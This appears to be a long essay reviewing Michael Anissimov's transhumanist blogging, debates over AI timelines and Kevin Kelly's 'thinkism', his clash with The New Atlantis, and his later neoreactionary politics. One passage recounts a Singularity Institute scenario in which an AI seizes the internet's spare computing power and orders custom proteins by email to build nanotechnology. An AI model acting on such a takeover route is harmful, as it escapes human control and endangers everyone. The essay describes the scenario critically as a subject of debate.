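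In "Responding to Alex Knapp at Forbes", Anissimov called it anthropocentric to think that a machine must copy the brain to be intelligent, since engineers had built aircraft, submarines and cars without copying birds, fish or horses. He cited research that models the brain as weighing probabilities, and told Knapp and Stross to cheer on the work instead of "making toasts to the eternal superiority" of their own species. Futurismic found this out of character, since neither man seemed to want AI to be impossible. Goertzel had meanwhile scolded Knapp in the comments at *Forbes*, to Anissimov's open delight, and Knapp apologised for the phrase "magical thinking".

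The comparison with birds is a good one, but it proves less than Anissimov wanted. It shows that there can be a second way to do something, but not that anyone has found it. People admired birds for thousands of years before they built an aeroplane.

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who had put questions about AI risk to both Stross and Hanson, pressed this point. He said nobody doubted that a machine could be intelligent without imitating people, but the best-known general theory of such a machine, AIXI, was no help in building one. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it, because it would need unlimited computation. Kruel compared the distance between AIXI and a working AI to the distance between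 a theoretical Turing machine with an infinite tape and a supercomputer as powerful as the brain. He thought finding a useful approximation of AIXI might be harder than understanding human intelligence.

One reply was that the theory of prediction behind AIXI has great practical importance. That may be so, but engineers did not develop today's AI by starting from AIXI. They trained large neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, on enormous amounts of human writing. Anissimov was right that nobody had to copy the brain, and Kruel was right that the abstract theory would not supply the method. Stross and Knapp also have some support, since much of what these networks learned came from people.

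Knapp's specific claims have held up poorly, and one was doubtful when he made it. He wrote that grandmasters could still beat or draw with computers because computers were no match for people at long-term strategy. But the program Deep Fritz had beaten the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in 2006, and in 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10. Kramnik did draw four of his six games, so Knapp was right about draws. He was also right that a chess program can only play chess. Knapp listed pattern recognition and learning among computers' weaknesses, but the next year a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

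His forecast of centuries now looks far too long. In March 2025 the research group METR estimated how long a task AI models could complete half the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The best model could complete tasks of about an hour, and that length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Models have improved further since then.

METR's tasks are mostly software, so they don't test everything that people can do. Stross once told Kruel that he would start stocking up on canned goods and ammunition when he saw a household robot that could clean a toilet or hem a pair of jeans, and software tests don't cover those skills. Still, within fifteen years of Knapp's article, machines could write working programs from plain English descriptions, and progress that fast is hard to reconcile with a forecast of centuries.

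Knapp could have known at the time that he was too confident. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen suggested that a reasonable person would put the chance of human-level AI within a century between 0.1 and 0.9. Nielsen had trouble taking an estimate of 0.01 seriously, because it would require an insight into human thought that nobody had. Knapp himself stressed how little anyone knew about thinking, which is a poor basis for ruling out human-level AI for centuries.

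Stross was wrong about what people would refuse to build. AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones, and they want that help to improve. His prediction of attentive, helpful machines is much more accurate as a description of what companies sell.

### Thought and experiment

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, accepted much of what Stross and Knapp doubted. In *Thinkism* (2008), on his blog The Technium, he saw nothing in physics or in our minds to prevent a machine as smart as a person, and thought a smarter one probable. He disagreed about what would happen next. If someone recognised a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, Kelly thought "not much" would happen the next day.

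He contrasted this with a scenario from the Singularity Institute. In it, an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and uses it to solve protein folding, the problem of how a protein's chemical sequence determines its shape. It emails laboratories to order custom proteins, which arrive by courier. Two days later the proteins assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly called the assumption behind such stories "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

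He argued that nobody can find out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but people still have to test them against the real thing at the real thing's speed. Kelly agreed that a super AI would speed science up. He denied only that the results would be instant. (In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter restatement, he added that imagination and persistence often beat a high IQ.)

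To illustrate the objection, suppose a project takes ten years, with nine spent waiting for experiments and one spent thinking. A mind that thinks infinitely fast would still need nine years, so it would finish only about 11% faster. In general, if waiting takes up a fraction *w* of the time, faster thinking can speed up the project by at most a factor of 1/*w*. The dispute is about how large *w* is, and whether a smarter mind could also shorten the waiting.

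The longest reply to Kelly is *Think Twice* (2013), which defends Anissimov's position. Anissimov may well have written it, but the surviving copy is a January 2013 repost that doesn't name an author, so it is safer not to treat it as his own words.

The writer first argued that people often have all the evidence they need but fail to use it. The ancient Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anyone saw a cell through one. A smarter mind might also need less data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon from a 42-pixel picture containing about 168 bits of information.

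The Napoleon example partly undercuts the essay's argument. Those 168 bits were enough because the participants had already seen many pictures of Napoleon. Someone who had never seen him wouldn't have recognized him, however long they studied the pixels. A clever mind can infer a lot from a small clue if it already has plenty of background data, but Kelly objected that nobody has that data for problems like ageing.

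*Think Twice* is stronger on experiments. It gives four ways to speed them up: running each one faster, getting more out of each one, running many at once, and choosing better ones. Laboratory robots could already test 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. With better sensors, researchers might learn from ten cells what then took a million. A researcher could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber, and repeat the test thousands of times, instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand.

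All of these methods reduce the waiting, but only the first shortens an experiment that is inherently slow. A thousand one-year studies run side by side still take a year. The writer suggested that artificial chemical networks might imitate a cell at higher speed, but someone would then have to check them against real cells, as Kelly had said.

The essay's claims about raw speed are less careful. It compares neurons, which fire about 200 times a second, with chips that run at two billion cycles a second, and concludes that a mind on a computer could think ten million times faster than a person. But the brain has billions of neurons working at once, and one tick of a chip accomplishes very little, so the ratio is not a measure of how fast anyone thinks. (The writer also slips in the sums. At that speed the time since the dinosaurs would take between six and seven years to live through, not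 2,400.)

Later progress on protein folding gave each side some support. By 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold could quickly and accurately predict the shapes of many proteins, where a laboratory might have spent months or years on a single one. However, it had learned from well over 100,000 shapes that researchers had worked out by experiment over about half a century.

The search for antibiotics is an example of the fourth method, choosing better experiments. In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a neural network to predict which molecules would stop bacteria from growing. It ranked a library of about 6,000 compounds so the team could test the most promising ones first, and one of these, halicin, killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria. *Think Twice* predicted this sort of time saving, though the researchers still had to grow the bacteria and treat infected mice, and the network could not speed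 up either step.

Kelly's claim that "thinkism doesn't work" was wrong if he meant it to cover every kind of problem. Mathematics needs hardly any experiments, and AI has advanced quickly there. In July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by solving five of its six problems. AI has since solved open research problems too.

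Medicine is different because trials in people are slow. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and had a candidate ready in about a year and a half. Trials in people began in 2021, and the results of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients came out only in 2025. Doctors have to give patients the drug and see what happens, and a smarter designer can't skip that. Better drug design might mean fewer failed trials, which would save years overall, but the last trial would still be slow.

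Kelly was therefore largely right about ageing and cancer, the examples he cared about most. His argument is much weaker against the intelligence explosion. An AI that improves AI runs most of its experiments on computers, where the main limits are hardware, electricity and money, not the speed of biological processes. A machine could become far more intelligent than people while its first new medicine was still in trials. Kelly's conclusion that people "can relax" doesn't follow, because the danger Anissimov described depended on the AI's abilities, not on how soon it could cure anyone.

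### Who may decide

In a short aside on law in his 2011 essay, Stross wrote that if conscious machines count morally, shutting one down might be murder. He added that society might restrict destructive research on "borderline autonomous intelligences", much as it already restricts research on human embryos. This was narrower than a call to regulate all AI research, and he meant it partly to protect the machines.

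Anissimov took it as a threat to the project. In a reply preserved by The New Atlantis, he said his side would do whatever it took, "within reason", to get a positive Singularity. "Governments are not going to stop us," he wrote, and if one country shut the work down, they would go to another.

The journal's response, a scathing post probably by the political scientist Charles Rubin, compared Anissimov's Singularity to Marx's communism, a future that nobody can describe but that everyone must reach. (The byline is uncertain, but First Things' *the future of human nature* (2009) names Rubin, Ari Schulman and Adam Keiper as the writers of the journal's blog on the subject, Futurisms.) The writer argued that if the goal must be reached, the goal determines what counts as "within reason", and the phrase soon comes to mean "by any means necessary", which the writer called "the logic of crusading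 totalitarianism".

Totalitarianism is a serious charge to bring against a small nonprofit whose employee had threatened to move abroad. Anissimov proposed only to avoid a government, not to seize one and force people to obey. But the criticism is partly right. Five months earlier he had called the Singularity the biggest threat to humanity. If a mistake could kill everyone, everyone has a stake in whether the work goes ahead, and they lose their say if the builders leave whenever a government objects.

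Anissimov could answer that careless groups would go ahead anyway, so the careful ones had to get there first. This fits his view that a ban was infeasible. But every group can use this argument, since each thinks it is careful. And a country that can't enforce its rules on careful developers can't enforce them on careless ones either.

In another post, The New Atlantis attacked the idea that the Singularity was inevitable. Its bloggers disagreed about whether the Singularity was possible, but all thought it would be a human choice, and a bad one. They quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". The post also made fun of Anissimov because malware had infected his blog's server and he had admitted to knowing nothing about viruses. The joke proves little, since people can understand a danger without being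 able to run a server. More seriously, the writer, who had a computer science degree, argued that programmers can't guarantee the behaviour of much simpler software, so a promise to build an AI that is certain to be friendly should worry people. Anissimov might have agreed that guaranteeing friendliness was hard, since he had said so himself, but he saw the difficulty as a reason to start work, not a reason to avoid it as the journal did.

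Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism who blogged at Amor Mundi, had made a broader political complaint in *Still More on Superlativity* (2007). He argued that talk of AGI and molecular nanotechnology treats technology as an independent force and gives it an almost religious importance. He said such talk stirs up irrational hopes and fears and draws attention away from the political struggles that decide who benefits from new technology and who bears its burdens. He thought small subcultures should have almost no role in directing those struggles, and he suspected some of them of disliking democracy. Carrico still got on well enough with Anissimov, whom he described in *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008) as a welcome commenter and a regular sparring partner.

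Nick Tarleton, who defended the Singularitarians in the comments, replied that Carrico was avoiding the technical questions. He argued that if a small group with modest resources could build an AGI powerful enough to give it an advantage over the rest of the world, the danger was real, however odd the people warning about it sounded. Carrico declined to discuss those questions. He regarded such debates as like monks counting angels on a pinhead, and said that the talk had its real effects in the present. Tarleton had the better argument, because the psychology of people who warn about a danger doesn't show how urgent it is.

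But large companies, not a small group with modest resources, have built advanced AI, using data centres that cost billions of dollars. That makes Carrico's questions about power and public control more pressing than they were in 2007. It also makes Anissimov's threat to leave harder to carry out, since a company can't easily move a data centre to escape a law it dislikes. Governments have begun to notice. In September 2025, for example, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release.

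## Neoreaction, the end of the blog and the 2015 book

Nobody who wrote about Accelerating Future seems to have recorded when its last post appeared or why it ended. Anissimov was still posting in June 2011, when he answered Stross and Knapp. By May 2013 he was writing political essays for another blog, More Right. He probably shifted his attention from one to the other between those dates, though he may have kept both going for a while.

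The date he left the Institute is just as unclear. His LessWrong entry said he "is" media director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute until an editor changed the verb to "was". The Institute took that name in 2013, which suggests he still worked there that year, but the evidence is weak because whoever updated the name may not have checked whether he had left.

### Malware and deleted posts

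The blog had technical trouble well before it ended. Anissimov posted a notice saying that malware had infected his server, Google had flagged the site, and he was backing everything up and reinstalling. The New Atlantis' *Transhumanist Tech Failures* reproduced the notice in a somewhat gleeful tone. The article is undated, but a comment under it mentions the recent nuclear accident in Japan, so it probably dates from the spring of 2011.

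Anissimov replied that he had always stressed that technology fails, and that only transhumanism drew attention to the technologies whose failure could cause extinction. *The Disinformation Campaign of Transhumanist ‘Caution’*, the journal's response, argued that only transhumanists were so keen to build those technologies in the first place.

After the site had been down for a few days, Anissimov published a post called "Security is Paramount" that described the relative safety of modern life as an aberration. He wrote that the last century had gone badly for the weak, and that Hitler and Stalin were "goofballs and amateurs" compared with the new kinds of intelligence that technology would make possible.

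The reinstallation didn't work or didn't last, because in a later post Anissimov admitted that the server was still infested. The same post made a jab at The New Atlantis. According to the journal, he then deleted a reader's critical comment, later removed the jab, and eventually deleted the whole post, all without telling readers. The journal kept a copy and invited people to check it against Yahoo's cache while the cache was still available. The cache no longer exists, so we have only the journal's word that the copy is accurate.

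He had deleted at least one other post, in which he welcomed the idea of deliberately warming the planet. That time he explained that warming might release methane from frozen deposits and run out of control.

There is no sign that the malware destroyed the archive, and Anissimov kept posting for months. But the original pages of the blog's most important posts, including the one from January 2011, have not been found, and his habit of revising makes the surviving quotations harder to use. A quotation may come from a version he changed an hour later or from a post he retracted. Even an accurate quotation from his post on warming the planet, for example, would not represent his settled view.

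Most of the people who quoted Anissimov were arguing with him, and they chose the passages they needed for their arguments. The New Atlantis' extract from "Security is Paramount" has two gaps, and readers can't tell what the missing text said. Munkittrick's extracts from the January 2011 post left out the step about "basic AI drives". The safest practice is to name the person who quoted the passage, give the date of the quotation if there is one, and avoid concluding that Anissimov overlooked a point because it is missing from the quotation.

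### More Right

Neoreaction began with Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer who started a political blog in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. He wanted to replace democracy with something like a company. Its chief executive would have absolute power, and only a board of directors could dismiss him. Others in the movement preferred older models, such as hereditary monarchy and aristocracy.

More Right was a group blog named as a pun on LessWrong. *More Right launched*, the founders' announcement to LessWrong's readers, traced the blog to letters among like-minded people in late 2012. The founders had begun by studying the cognitive science of human reasoning's failings and ended up reading "serious 19th century gentlemen denouncing democracy".

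The announcement got a mixed reception. Some readers were glad that arguments about race and seduction techniques would have a place outside LessWrong. Others objected that the new blog, which questioned whether ordinary people should have a say in government, took comments only in a monthly open thread and asked critics to send email. One reader in Russia wanted to dispute a passing remark by "Mike", evidently Anissimov, that presented Vladimir Putin as an efficient modern autocrat. The reader described a bureaucracy paralysed by corruption and an economy that depended on looting natural resources, but didn't think the point was worth an email.

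*Neoreactionary movement*, a RationalWiki article, has the fullest list of Anissimov's political posts. It mocks the movement throughout, but it gives dates and links to archived copies. In December 2013 Anissimov set out six principles. He rejected equality in every form, sided with the right against the left, and thought hierarchy and traditional sex roles were basically good. He also dismissed libertarianism and thought democracy was so flawed that it should be abolished. In February 2014 he began a series on Julius Evola, a twentieth-century Italian reactionary philosopher.

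He also wrote a book, *A Critique of Democracy: A Guide for Neoreactionaries*. The movement's usual case against democracy was partly economic. Neoreactionaries argued that elected governments borrow and spend too much because politicians who hold power for a few years have little reason to care what happens afterwards. A king, they said, looks after his country because he owns it and will pass it to his children. They added that rule by a competent few would be more orderly, because nobody would have to compete for votes.

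The argument about ownership has some force, since people often take better care of what they own. But an owner can also squander an inheritance, as when Philip II of Spain defaulted on his debts four times, and a country can't easily get rid of a king who does.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and was popular on LessWrong, published the best-known rebuttal, the "Anti-Reactionary FAQ", in October 2013. It ran to about 30,000 words and concentrated on Anissimov's claims. Alexander had earlier written a sympathetic summary of neoreaction, which made it hard to argue that he misunderstood it.

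Alexander mostly attacked claims that people could check. Reactionaries thought kings had kept their countries more stable than elected governments do, and he answered with the long record of usurpations, revolts and wars of succession. They thought society had been decaying for centuries, and he answered with figures on crime and other matters. He also pointed to North Korea, a strictly ordered modern state in which absolute power passes from father to son.

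Neoreactionaries replied that communists had founded North Korea, so it was no test of traditional monarchy. That distinction is fair, but if a hereditary ruler with total control can still ruin a country, then ownership and order aren't enough to produce good government. The case for monarchy then has to rest on something else, such as religion or custom.

Anissimov disputed particular facts in Alexander's argument, and sympathetic readers thought he had caught several errors. Those readers didn't list the errors, and his reply is known mainly through such remarks, so it is hard to tell whether the errors affected Alexander's main conclusions.

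Ten years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, Alexander doubted that the rebuttal had been worth writing. Both supporters and opponents had assumed that he must like neoreaction because he wrote about it at such length, and opponents had harassed him. He described the movement as "a few hundred very online people" playing at monarchy. It had promoted rule by competent elites just before American conservatives turned to Donald Trump, who ran against elites. The alt-right then won over the young readers who wanted something shocking.

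Alexander also thought that events had weakened the case for autocracy. In the early 2010s, China, Russia and Dubai could pass for well-run dictatorships. Then Putin invaded Ukraine and Xi Jinping mismanaged China's economy. Alexander admitted that a few bad years prove little and that the comparison might look different by 2030. Still, the Russian reader of More Right had judged Putin's competence more accurately in 2013 than Anissimov had.

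Alexander's verdict that neoreaction "went nowhere" fits Anissimov's branch of it better than Yarvin's. The writer Elizabeth Sandifer said in a 2022 Current Affairs interview, *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*, that Yarvin had influenced Peter Thiel and J. D. Vance, who was then running for the US Senate. Vance became vice president in January 2025.

### Shared roots or a few people

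The press discovered the movement in November 2013, when Klint Finley published "Geeks for Monarchy: The Rise of the Neoreactionaries" on the technology site TechCrunch. Finley called neoreaction a minority view. *Silicon Valley's Dark Enlightenment?* (2018), by Hope not Hate, a British group that monitors the far right, quoted him on this and suggested that most of the overlap with the technology industry came from convergence, since many people in the industry were already libertarians and some libertarians were losing patience with democracy.

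Sandifer argued for a closer connection between neoreaction and Yudkowsky's followers, who call themselves rationalists. She had written a book on the subject, *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. Its title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. (Anissimov thought people were foolish not to take the idea seriously. Yudkowsky, by Sandifer's own account, doesn't believe in it.)

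*Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a 2016 Eruditorum Press article, listed links between neoreaction and rationalism. Yarvin had commented on Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky got his start, and Thiel had given money to both men's projects. Anissimov's blog More Right took its name from LessWrong. The article also reported that, according to people who had been active on LessWrong, a significant part of the community was openly neoreactionary and a larger part was willing to take such ideas seriously. It said that Yudkowsky "is not a neoreactionary" and apologised for any past suggestion that he was.

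Some of these links are weaker than they look. A rich man can fund two unrelated projects, and Sandifer's list includes Alexander, who wrote the most-read refutation of the movement. In the 2022 interview she said that Yarvin found his first readers on Overcoming Bias, but the RationalWiki article traces him to the right-wing blog 2Blowhards, which published his first manifesto as a guest post. The two accounts are also not fully independent, because David Gerard, who wrote much of RationalWiki's material on the basilisk, edited Sandifer's book.

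Yudkowsky repeatedly rejected the connection. In a note on LessWrong he pointed out that only 30 of the 1,195 people who answered the site's 2012 survey, or 2.5%, had identified as reactionary. He thought Yarvin's comments on the early Overcoming Bias, which drew some of Yarvin's readers to the blog, were enough to explain why the share was higher than in the general population. He complained that Finley and other journalists had invented Yarvin's popularity, and he recommended Alexander's rebuttal. In 2016 he was still saying he wanted nothing to do with the movement. MIRI itself is not known to have commented.

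The survey doesn't quite settle the matter, because it counted people who accepted the label, while Sandifer's larger group was people who were merely willing to listen. LessWrong's readers prided themselves on hearing out strange arguments. That habit led some of them to take AI risk seriously when few others did, and it may have led a few to support monarchy. But being willing to listen is much less than sharing a philosophy, and most of those who listened were not persuaded. Anissimov's conversion looked like part of a trend because he was prominent as the Institute's former media director.

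### Whether the politics affects the AI arguments

Anissimov tried to combine his two interests in a May 2013 essay, "Reconciling Transhumanism and Neoreaction", which is known chiefly through RationalWiki's unfriendly summary. According to that summary, he argued that new technologies would soon give enormous power to ordinary people, who were too selfish to use it well. He thought this could destroy civilization or even drive humans extinct, so he wanted a new aristocracy to keep the most advanced technologies for itself.

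The first half of this argument comes from Accelerating Future, where Anissimov had warned for years that nanotechnology and AI could kill everyone. The second half doesn't follow from the first. The fear that careless people will misuse a technology is a reason to restrict it, but elected governments already restrict explosives and dangerous germs. Anissimov needed a separate argument that aristocrats would be more careful than officials who answer to voters. His plan is also hard to reconcile with his earlier view that relinquishment was infeasible, since an aristocracy would have to impose it on nearly the whole population.

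Anissimov's AI arguments don't draw on neoreaction. In the January 2011 post, he argues that a machine with the wrong goals is dangerous whoever owns it. Specifying the right goals would be as hard for a king as for a parliament. He was already a neoreactionary when his 2014 chapter on AIs that sell their labour came out, but its calculations don't depend on the form of government either.

RationalWiki suggested a deeper resemblance, because MIRI hoped for a single Friendly AI that would rule for the good of all, much like an ideal king. The comparison has some merit, since both plans give one ruler great power and rely on that ruler being benevolent. But Friendly AI was supposed to serve what humanity as a whole wants, while Anissimov's first principle was that people are not equal. The comparison works better as a criticism of concentrated power than as evidence of a shared ideology.

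### *Our Accelerating Future*

By 2015 Anissimov was in trouble with other neoreactionaries too. That spring a group called the Hestia Society claimed the leadership of the movement and pushed him out. In August he returned to his old subject in *Our Accelerating Future: How Superintelligence, Nanotechnology, and Transhumanism Will Transform the Planet*.

Most of what is known about the book comes from 33rd Square's *Our Accelerating Future* (2015), a technology blog announcement that reads like the publisher's copy. It describes a collection of short articles for newcomers on AI, nanotechnology and cybernetic enhancement. The topics include what would make advanced AIs friends or foes, and whether machines or enhanced humans would reach superintelligence first. The announcement gives no price, publisher or format.

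Anissimov still defined the Singularity as smarter-than-human intelligence, as he had in his 2008 argument with Jones, though he now added as a footnote that such a mind might improve itself further. He preferred this definition to Kurzweil's partly because, he said, it was the "easiest to defend".

The announcement calls cybernetic enhancement and transhumanism the most important sequence of events on the road to the Singularity, but Anissimov's 2007 ranking of transhumanist technologies put AGI first and cybernetics sixth. He may have changed his mind, or the copywriter may have emphasized enhancement because it was a more cheerful subject than extinction.

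The book also has a chapter or passage on the top transhumanist technologies, so it evidently reused some of the blog's subjects. It's unclear whether it also reused the blog's text, because the announcement doesn't identify any chapter as an old post and nobody seems to have compared the book with the blog. Dvorsky's copy of the 2007 ranking would be a good place to start that comparison.

33rd Square likened the book to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the year before, and mentioned that Elon Musk and Bill Gates had praised Bostrom, though that praise isn't evidence about Anissimov's book. The two books are similar in subject, since both authors cared about what a smarter mind would do and had little interest in trend curves. But *Superintelligence* is a single long argument by an academic philosopher about the routes to such a mind, the speed of its rise and the ways people might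 control it, while Anissimov wrote short introductory pieces with a different purpose.

The other endorsements are weak. An unnamed reviewer called it the most fascinating transhumanist book since Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and the life-extension researcher Aubrey de Grey praised Anissimov rather than the book, calling him "one of the most intelligent transhumanists". No independent review is known. The biography in the announcement mentions the Institute, the Summit and Anissimov's work for Kurzweil's company, but not More Right or *A Critique of Democracy*.
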